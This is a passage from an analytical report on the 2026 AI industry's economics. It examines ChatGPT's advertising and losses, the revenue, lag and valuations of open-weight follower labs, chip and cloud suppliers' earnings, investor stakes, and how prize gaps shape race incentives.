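OpenAI hopes to earn money from everyone else through advertising. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in February, and by May an average of 17 percent of daily users saw them. In the United States, ads appeared in 14 percent of desktop chats in May and 26 percent in June. How much the ads were earning was still unclear in November, when OpenAI presented its third-quarter results to investors.

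To cover OpenAI's third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion, ads would have to earn about $10 per quarter from each of the nearly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, plus the cost of selling and running the ads. Advertising doesn't have to cover the whole loss alone, because much of it comes from research and from serving businesses. But each free conversation uses computing power, so more users also mean higher costs.

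ChatGPT's lead in users has therefore not given OpenAI a lead in profit. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on revenue and operating results with far fewer consumers. Google can accept losses on Gemini if Gemini keeps people using the search engine and other products that already make money. OpenAI has no comparable business to protect, so ChatGPT has to cover its own costs.

### An eroding lead or a shift toward distribution

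ChatGPT's falling share could mean that its early lead is shrinking to a more ordinary size as rivals catch up. It could also mean that the market is moving toward whichever company controls the phones, browsers and search engines people use to reach an assistant. In that case Google might eventually win most of the market, as it did in web search.

Distribution does not seem to decide the outcome. Gemini has Google's phone system and search engine behind it, but its share of web visits fell from 26.7 to 25.0 percent after the spring, while Claude, which has neither, gained share. The companies' own user counts also show no clear movement toward Google in 2026. Gemini grew by about a third, from 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025 to more than a billion in August, and ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about as much between March and the autumn.

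These figures fit an eroding lead better, but they leave out Google Search, where distribution may matter most. Google now shows AI-written answers in 62 percent of US searches, according to Graphite, and its conversational AI Mode had 491 million US web visits in August. Neither counts as use of Gemini. If people start asking Google Search what they now ask an assistant, ChatGPT could lose much of its business while its share of the assistant market stays high. So far, most ChatGPT users have kept using Google Search as well.

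Moore thinks the market may come to look more like mobile operating systems, where Apple and Google both built very valuable businesses, than like web search. If so, the second-place company would still have a large business. The comparison is plausible for assistants that manage people's email, shopping and calendars, because different people want different things from them. An assistant that only answers questions is more like a search engine, and a good default may be enough to keep most people from trying another.

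A single worldwide winner is unlikely in either case. China requires AI providers to register, store data in the country and follow its censorship rules, and sanctions restrict US tools in Russia. Moore found no meaningful use of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in either country. People there use assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao and Yandex's Alice instead.

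## Developers behind the frontier: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Meta and xAI

Many developers sell or give away AI models that are some months behind the best. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are Chinese, Mistral is French, and Meta and xAI are American. Most of them have published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their revenue, losses and share prices give some idea of what a developer behind the leaders is worth.

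### DeepSeek in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview four months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well as the finished version of o1 in mathematics and programming. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it had not fully caught up.

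DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. News reports spread the idea that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

This covers only V3's final training, not earlier research and experiments, salaries or the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the chip time needed to turn V3 into R1 at $294,000. These may be fair estimates of what the training runs cost, but a new competitor would also have to pay for the earlier experiments.

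On January 27, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17 percent, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. Investors seemed to fear that developers would need fewer chips. Nvidia had more than recovered by July, when it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

DeepSeek won few business customers in the following months. In the mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, it had 1 percent of business usage and Meta's Llama models had 9 percent. Open models together had 13 percent, down from 19 percent six months earlier. Menlo attributes this to weaker performance, the difficulty of running open models, and reluctance to send data to Chinese companies. One customer tried Llama and DeepSeek in early prototypes but moved all its work to closed models because the open ones could not keep up.

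The survey does not cover DeepSeek's customers in China. Use of an open model also may not bring its developer any money, since a business can run R1 on its own computers or buy access from another company.

### How followers catch up

Followers learn from each other as well as from the leaders, and published research spares them many experiments. Zhipu's financial filings, for example, mention two methods that DeepSeek had published: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question.

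These developers can also do more with the same computing power as methods improve. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives an example from Zhipu, which is now called Z.AI and has also used the name Knowledge Atlas. Its GLM-5.3 model has the same design and size as GLM-5.2. The company gave it one month of extra practice on long tasks, and reports that it then completed over 50 percent more of the work in the company's own coding test. Zhipu also says its cost of producing a token fell by 80 percent in the first half of the year.

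Hiring brings in knowledge that nobody has published. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on Llama at Meta, and the third came from Google's DeepMind. In 2025 Meta was trying to catch up, so it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Employees also carried knowledge between companies in the disk drive industry, but by 2025 a follower had to pay far more to hire such people.

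Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer that is behind sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers include the reasoning, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the results. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train several small models from Alibaba and Meta. One of these models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

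OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. A leader can hide its model's reasoning and block suspicious accounts, but it must still show its answers to customers. Distillation lowers the follower's costs most when a better model already exists, so it is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead.

### How far behind they are

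The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months. The lag was once much longer. Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

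Followers are further behind in some skills. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested only computer security skills. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in computer security. It also found a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

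Developers' own comparisons can lead to very different conclusions. Zhipu reports that its model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test involving software vulnerabilities. A model can lead on one test and still be half a year behind across several, particularly if its developer chooses which test to report.

Public tests may also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, since developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight. But people who run private tests often access Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may run the models badly and make the gap look too large.

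A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time since any closed model first reached the open model's score. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2.

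Zhipu reports a score of 60 for GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in late August, which suggests that it matched Fable 5 within about three months. But Artificial Analysis often revises the index, so the two scores may not be comparable.

All these measures start when the leader releases a model, so they miss any models the leader is already using internally. This omission would matter most if AI speeds up AI research.

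### What followers earn

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish accounts. Zhipu's figures for 2025 come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. MiniMax's figures come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and, for the first half of 2026, its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

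xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. SpaceX reports it together with the social network X. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), the two had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, up from $2.62 billion in 2024, while their loss rose from $1.56 billion to $6.4 billion. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gives their revenue for the first quarter of 2026, and Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) gives their loss.

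| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating result | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2025 | 724 million yuan (about $100 million) | −3.79 billion yuan (about −$530 million) | Audited accounts |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | −2.15 billion yuan (about −$320 million) | Unaudited accounts |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79 million | −$281 million | Audited accounts; result calculated from the separate items |
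| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $117 million | −$326 million | Unaudited accounts; result calculated in the same way |
| xAI and X, 2025 | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | Press reports of SpaceX's share prospectus |
| xAI and X, first quarter of 2026 | $818 million | −$2.5 billion | Press reports of SpaceX's share prospectus |
| Mistral, early 2026 | Run rate above $400 million | Not published | Chief executive's statement to the *Financial Times* |
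| Meta, whole company, 2025 | $201 billion | $83 billion | Company accounts, which do not separate AI |

DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, and press estimates of their revenue are too uncertain to compare with these figures. DeepSeek published a calculation that, on one day in February 2025, it would have taken in $562,027 and spent $87,072 on computing if it had charged R1's full price for every token. At that rate, its revenue would be about $205 million a year. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower because it gave many tokens away or sold them at a discount.

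Followers' revenue is growing fast. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times what it was a year earlier, and MiniMax's was nearly four times. But the two companies together took in about $259 million. Anthropic took in roughly $16 billion in the same six months, about 60 times as much, judging by its reported revenue and growth rates.

Zhipu was about two years behind Anthropic in sales, while the best open models were only months behind in capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's revenue grew from almost nothing to about $100 million a year during 2023. Zhipu reached that level in 2025.

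A lag of a few months may therefore cost a developer most of the available revenue, but the lag is unlikely to be the only cause of low revenue. Many Western businesses also avoid Chinese suppliers, export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and giving models away reduces sales.

xAI doesn't face those particular obstacles, but it is hard to tell how much its models earn. The AI unit brought in about 17 percent of SpaceX's revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Tunguz. Without X's advertising, its share was 6.7 percent, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is about $1.25 billion, and it still includes other income from X. Anthropic has agreed to pay the same amount every month until May 2029 to use xAI's data centers, according to the newsletter theinnovationattorney. xAI could therefore earn far more from renting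 computers to a leader than it has earned from its own models.

Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, and for years it gave its AI models away. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model. Better AI can help Meta choose which posts and advertisements users see, so the company can profit from AI without leading the race, although its accounts do not show by how much.

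### Why none of them makes a profit from models

None of the followers with separate accounts made an operating profit. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu spent about $3.25 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $6.20 in 2025, and MiniMax spent about $3.80, down from about $4.60. Spending at xAI and X rose from about $3 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to $4 in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI, which also loses money, spent about $2.09 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to its adjusted figures.

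The losses come mostly from research, not from selling each answer below cost. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the direct cost of its services by 252 million yuan, and MiniMax's by about $21 million. Without research, Zhipu would have had an operating loss of 15 million yuan instead of 2.15 billion, and MiniMax would have lost about $29 million instead of $326 million.

Neither company can stop doing research, because a developer that stops training new models falls another month behind every month. A follower saves money by copying, but it still has to pay for a new model each time the leader advances, and it must spread that cost over far fewer sales.

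Competing more directly with the leaders has also lowered Zhipu's margin. In 2025 it earned 74 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, at a margin of 49 percent. In the first half of 2026 it earned 87 percent through its online services, at a margin of 25 percent. The online margin had improved from slightly below zero a year earlier, but the shift to online services reduced the company's overall margin from 50 to 26 percent.

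Late entrants have therefore earned revenue from selling models but, so far, no profit. Their losses might shrink if sales keep growing faster than research costs. Zhipu's revenue rose by 763 million yuan from a year earlier, but its operating loss also grew, by 247 million.

### A large share of use, a small share of revenue

Followers look much more successful when measured by tokens instead of money. If open models had 30 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, the upper limit in Demirer and colleagues' figures, and cost a tenth as much as other models on average, they would receive only about 4 percent of the spending.

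MiniMax says its M2 was the first Chinese model to exceed 50 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, that would bring in $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. MiniMax also reports that its next major version, M2.5, quickly reached the top of OpenRouter's rankings in February 2026. Its sales to developers and businesses totaled $74 million in the six months that included that month.

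Zhipu reported an even larger total from its test of GLM-5.3-Flash, a low-cost model that it offered under another name before the official release in August 2026. It said that people used more than 62 trillion tokens in six days on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode, and that the model became the most used on both. At ten cents per million tokens, this would have earned about $6 million, compared with the roughly $1.1 billion that Anthropic took in during an average six days between July and September. Developers often offer such anonymous models free, so the test may have earned nothing.

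Token rankings can also mislead because they don't show whether the work is economically valuable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received. That is surely an exaggeration, but Menlo's figure of 1 percent points in the same direction. Cloutier and colleagues think this has changed, because GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If they are right, followers could begin to win the customers who pay most.

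Zhipu's prices are some evidence for this. Its average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and August, while its customers' token use rose more than fortyfold. A company that could compete only by being cheap would probably have lost customers. But Zhipu also reports a shortage of computing power, which makes it easier for any supplier to raise prices.

### How imitation lowers prices

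A leader can charge a high price until a follower offers a close substitute. Then it has to cut its price, improve its product or lose some sales. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that cost $4.40 per million output tokens. OpenAI had announced the model in December, so it was not simply a response to R1. Still, within five months of o1-preview, customers could buy reasoning models at a small fraction of o1's price.

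Price falls like this are common. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Imitation explains only part of these falls, because developers also find cheaper ways to run their own models. Zhipu, for example, says GLM-5.3-Flash outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price.

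Competition makes users more likely to benefit from those savings. Suppose a million tokens are worth $100 to a customer and cost $2 to produce. A leader without competitors charges $60, so the customer gains $40 and the leader $58. If a follower then offers the same quality for $3 and the leader matches it, the customer gains $97 and whichever company makes the sale gains $1. The technology still creates $98 of value, but developers keep almost none of it. The lower price also lets more people afford the technology.

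Imitation of this kind narrows the prize gap mainly by making the winner poorer. In the example, the follower gains at most $1, while the leader loses at least $57. This changes the incentive to hurry just as sharing the prize would. A follower still needs investors or a rich parent company, because such small margins cannot pay for research.

Leaders can escape part of this pressure by releasing better models. According to Menlo, the price of an individual model could fall tenfold without customers saving money, because they moved to the newest model. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 percent of Anthropic's users were using Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83 to 16 percent. If followers take four months to catch up and the leader releases a better model every four months, the leader always sells a model that nobody else has matched.

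By 2026 competition was also affecting the prices of the newest models. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices that summer and autumn. Mo and Baptista of Reuters report that in China, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices while Zhipu was raising its own. Followers also compete with each other, and a customer who does not need the best model can choose among several that are equally far behind.

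### Share value without profit

Investors have valued some followers highly despite their losses. MiniMax first sold shares to the public at HK$165. They closed at HK$821 on March 3, 2026, according to Yicai's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*.

This success made MiniMax's accounts look worse. The company reported a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, but $1.59 billion of that was an accounting charge on investors' preferred shares, which MiniMax did not have to pay in cash. Accounting rules treated these shares as a debt until the listing, so the debt grew as the company became more valuable.

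Zhipu's shares rose even more. Its accounts imply a listing price of about HK$116 in January 2026. In July it sold 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion). The sale increased its share count by only 4.4 percent but raised six times as much as the listing. The money would cover about six years of operating losses at the early 2026 rate.

At the July price, Zhipu is worth about $95 billion, or about 6 percent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its listing. But Zhipu's revenue in the first half of the year was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's.

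Zhipu was valued at more than 300 times its annualized first-half revenue. The multiple for Anthropic was about 22, based on its third-quarter revenue. Investors may expect Zhipu to keep growing quickly or to benefit from a Chinese market that American developers can't easily enter. Scarcity may also have raised Zhipu's share price, since few companies that mainly develop AI models have listed their shares.

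Other followers' valuations are harder to interpret. The Dutch chip equipment maker ASML led an investment in September 2025 that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 reportedly valued it at $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies and SpaceX paid in shares, so no independent buyer tested that price.

Founders and early investors who sell at such prices make money even if the company never makes a profit, in which case their gains come from later buyers of the shares. Share value is the strongest evidence that followers can be well rewarded, but it depends on profits that none of these model businesses has yet reported.

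### Buyouts of challengers that gave up

Some developers with little revenue stopped trying to build leading general models, and large technology companies paid for their staff and technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, another of its founders and most of its roughly 70 employees. It also agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly for the right to use Inflection's models. According to press reports, Inflection's investors would get back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. Microsoft's payment alone could not have covered that for every investor, because Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion.

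Adept made software agents that could operate other programs. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and many of his colleagues. Amazon reportedly paid about $330 million to license Adept's technology, and Adept's investors, who had put in $414 million, roughly got their money back.

Character.AI's investors did much better. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google to start the company, which let people talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google hired them back in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The deal valued Character.AI at about two and a half times its $1 billion valuation in the previous funding round. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Shazeer personally made hundreds of millions of dollars. About 30 of the roughly 130 employees moved to Google, and the others stayed at Character.AI, which stopped building its own large models.

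A buyout rewards founders who did not win the race. Founders did best in these deals, receiving money or new jobs at companies with far more chips. Investors got anything from roughly their money back to a large profit. How employees fared depended on whether the buyer wanted them and how many shares they owned.

Such deals leave losers better off, but they may also attract more competitors. Suppose a founder has a 10 percent chance of winning 1,000 and gets nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 100, and each extra percentage point of winning is worth 10. If failure brings a buyout of 300, the expected reward rises to 370, but each extra point is worth only 7. The founder then has less reason to cut safety in order to win, but more reason to enter the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller prize gap makes the race safer and more teams make it more dangerous, so buyouts could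 raise or lower the danger.

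## Chip makers and cloud companies: earning from the race without leading it

Most of the money that AI developers take in goes to chip makers and cloud companies, which get it whether or not their customer wins the race. Anthropic's spending on computing grew by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57 percent of its revenue.

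### Nvidia's revenue and profit

Nvidia reported another record quarter in November 2026.

| | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Revenue from data centers | $89.0 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Gross margin (share of revenue left after direct costs) | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Operating profit | $63.7 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Net profit | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion |

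In the later quarter, Nvidia kept 67 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit. Its revenue was more than four times that of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. It also spent $28.1 billion on dividends and buying back shares, slightly more than the two labs' combined revenue.

Nvidia has many other customers. Of its data center revenue, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The labs use some of the chips these customers buy, because they rent computers from cloud companies. Other chips are used for work unrelated to the race, such as choosing which ads people see. Buyers also use a chip for several years, so a quarter's chip sales are not directly comparable with a quarter's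 revenue from AI.

### Why suppliers keep so much

Chips and data centers are complementary assets in Teece's sense. A model earns nothing without them, and they are much harder to copy than a training method. DeepSeek needed months to follow OpenAI into reasoning models, but a rival to Nvidia needs years to design a chip, and then needs factories, memory and software.

Capacity is scarce too, so Anthropic relied on expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that long-term contracts for memory chips account for most of the latest increase. Nvidia would have less reason to order so far ahead if it expected plentiful supplies.

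The race itself adds to suppliers' income. In a standard model of contests by the economist Gordon Tullock, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose two equal labs compete by buying computing power. If one spends *x*, its rival spends *y*, and *G* is the prize gap, the first lab expects the loser's reward plus

*Gx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

The lab keeps spending until another dollar brings only one more dollar of expected reward. For two equal labs, this happens when each spends *G*/4.

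| Split of a total reward of 100 | Prize gap | Each lab spends | Suppliers receive | Each lab expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60/40 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 45 |

Suppliers receive five times as much when the winner takes all, whichever lab wins. They also earn more when more labs compete. With five equal labs and a single prize of 100, total spending would be 80.

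Nvidia's results are therefore what one would expect if labs believed in a large prize gap. But they do not prove that labs do, since a chip shortage and ordinary growth in demand would also raise Nvidia's revenue.

### Competition from Google's and Amazon's chips

Nvidia's high margin gives its largest customers a reason to design their own chips. At a gross margin of 75 percent, a chip that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $25 to supply. If a cloud company can make a chip for the same $25 that does half the work, two of them replace one Nvidia chip for $50, although the company must also pay for design work and extra electricity.

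Google and Amazon both make AI chips, and Anthropic uses them to develop and run Claude. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more capacity on Google's chips, which Google and other providers would deliver from 2028 to 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Over four years that is $31 billion to $38 billion a year, which is a lot for a single customer but only 7 to 9 percent of Nvidia's current annual rate of data center sales.

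Nvidia's sales show only weak signs of this competition. Sales to the largest cloud and internet companies, which are most likely to have their own chips, grew 71 percent in a year, compared with 195 percent for other data center customers. In the latest quarter, however, sales to the largest companies grew faster. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72 percent next quarter on revenue of about $130 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. Competition could explain the decline, but so could expensive memory or the cost of introducing new chips. Even at the lower margin, Nvidia's gross profit would rise from about $87 billion to $93 billion.

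If labs switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's, Google gains at Nvidia's expense. The labs gain only if the competition lowers what they pay.

### The money around Anthropic

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. At its third-quarter revenue rate, the company would need more than 13 years to take in that much.

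Three cloud companies account for almost a third of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the cloud companies deliver it. The Amazon contract runs until April 2036, and Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

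The cloud companies also earn money by selling Claude to their own customers. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The fees Anthropic paid to sales partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that increase went to the cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of their Claude sales, far more than the 16 cents Reuters calculated for Amazon and Google in 2025.

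Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic. After the listing, Amazon will hold 14.7 percent of the shares and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's share would rise to 23.8 percent if it converted all its loans to Anthropic into shares. Other reports give lower percentages because they also count shares that employees and lenders may receive later.

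Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion and Google's by about $1.8 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At that price, Amazon's stake was worth about $185 billion and Google's about $175 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion, including loans it has not yet converted into shares.

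Amazon's own AI models have been much less successful. Amazon receives at most 5 percent of business spending on model APIs, according to Menlo's 2026 figures. A company can therefore trail badly with its own model and still make an enormous gain when a rival does well. So far this gain is mostly unrealized, and it would shrink if Anthropic's share price fell.

The stakes give Amazon and Google little formal control. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners, and Amazon has no seat on its board. But both companies have influence as suppliers and lenders. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn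 chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

Microsoft owned 24 percent of OpenAI in September 2026, down from about 27 percent a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Quartz (2026) reports that a source told CNBC the rate is 20 percent, but neither company has confirmed it publicly.

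Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments to it will continue through 2030 at the same rate, up to a total limit, and no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others and sell through any cloud company. Because the payments are limited, if OpenAI became very successful, Microsoft would benefit mainly through its shares in OpenAI and its right to use the technology.

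Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI between July and September 2026. This was more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*), and about as much as OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter. If OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, that share would be about $2 billion, leaving roughly $8 billion for cloud services. OpenAI can spend this much only because investors cover its losses.

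Microsoft has so far earned far more from OpenAI as a supplier than it has recorded as an owner. Its investments in OpenAI added $207 million to its net profit in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, after reducing it by $3.1 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

### How a stake narrows the prize gap

The following example uses invented numbers. A cloud company builds its own AI model, owns 25 percent of one lab and has no stake in another. The winning model is worth 100 to its owners, and the other two are worth nothing. The cloud company also earns 20 by renting out computers, whoever wins.

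| The cloud company has | Its own model wins | The lab it part-owns wins | The unrelated lab wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its model | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Its model and the rental business | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Its model, the rental business and the stake | 120 | 45 | 20 |

The rental business makes losing more comfortable, but it adds the same amount whoever wins, so the prize gap stays at 100. The stake narrows the gap to 75 if the part-owned lab wins, but doesn't change it if the unrelated lab wins.

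The calculation is similar when losing models are worth something. Consider only the cloud company's model and the part-owned lab. If the winner is worth *W*, the loser is worth *L* and the cloud company's stake is *a*, it gets *W* + *aL* when its own model wins and *L* + *aW* when the lab does. The difference is

(1 − *a*)(*W* − *L*).

A 25 percent stake therefore removes a quarter of the gap, whether the split is 100/0 or 60/40.

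Real stakes are smaller. Google's 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic would shrink the gap, for Google, between winning and losing to Anthropic by about a seventh. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if Google trailed Anthropic by 0.1 in a winner-takes-all race, the stake would let Anthropic raise its safety only from 0.10 to about 0.12. If Anthropic were behind, the stake would not help, because Anthropic owns no part of Google and would be as eager to overtake Google as before.

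A stake also gives its owner a reason to help the part-owned lab win. In the example, if the part-owned lab's chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points at the unrelated lab's expense, the cloud company's expected return rises by 2.5. The company might therefore hurry less with its own model but pay for the lab's chips, leaving the race as a whole no slower.

### Whether the data centers will pay

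These earnings depend on customers continuing to spend. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors have become more skeptical that returns from AI will justify the cost of building data centers and the debt used to finance them. Hindustan Times also reports concern that spending on AI may be growing faster than demand.

Suppose a data center costs 100 to build and 5 a year to run, and lasts five years before its chips are out of date. If it earns 30 a year in rent, it takes in 150 and makes a profit of 25. If rents fall by a third, it takes in 100 and loses 25. The owner bears this loss first because the chip maker has already been paid, but the chip maker loses sales later, when the owner stops ordering.

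A downturn would hurt Nvidia too. Its direct costs were about $29 billion in the latest quarter, so its $390 billion of supply commitments would cover more than three years of purchases at that rate. The commitments make sense if sales grow quickly, but otherwise Nvidia may have to pay for parts it can't sell.

Some suppliers also finance their customers. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's listing. Rijo reports that Anthropic also pays rent for chips by issuing Broadcom $42 billion of notes, a form of debt. The 9 percent annual interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so $1 billion of debt would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years.

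Critics call such arrangements circular. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales but has no more cash than before. It has exchanged chips for shares in the lab, which are worth something only if the lab eventually earns money from its own customers. Circular funding explains part of the demand for computing, but the $26 billion share sale would cover only about 3 percent of Anthropic's commitments.

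Long contracts don't remove the risk either. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted business still to deliver in September, and OpenAI had promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. A customer that runs out of money can't honor such a promise, and Microsoft might rather renegotiate than force the customer into bankruptcy.

Several kinds of evidence would suggest that companies had built too much:

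- **Falling rents:** computing power becomes cheaper to rent faster than it becomes cheaper to supply.
- **Unused capacity:** labs pay for computers they don't need, or ask to delay or shrink their commitments.
- **Write-downs:** cloud companies admit in their accounts that chips or buildings are worth less than they paid.
- **Late payment:** what customers owe grows faster than what they buy.

The evidence from autumn 2026 points more to a shortage of computing power than to a surplus. Anthropic still had too little. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up 20 percent in three months, but OpenAI's revenue had grown by nearly 50 percent.

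But a shortage today doesn't guarantee that customers will want the data centers planned for 2030. If Anthropic spread its commitments evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue of $68 billion at an annual rate. It can afford these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing, and the 2026 price cuts make that harder. If businesses keep using more tokens without spending much more, as in Ramp's data for August and September, data centers could lose money even when full.

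## Automated AI research: could a small lead become decisive?

Developers have lost revenue by being a few months behind the leaders, but they can still catch up. That could change if one lab automates its research first, because its better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. Rivals still working at the old pace would fall further behind every month. This feedback loop is the strongest case for a winner-takes-all payoff in AI.

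### Sudden or gradual progress

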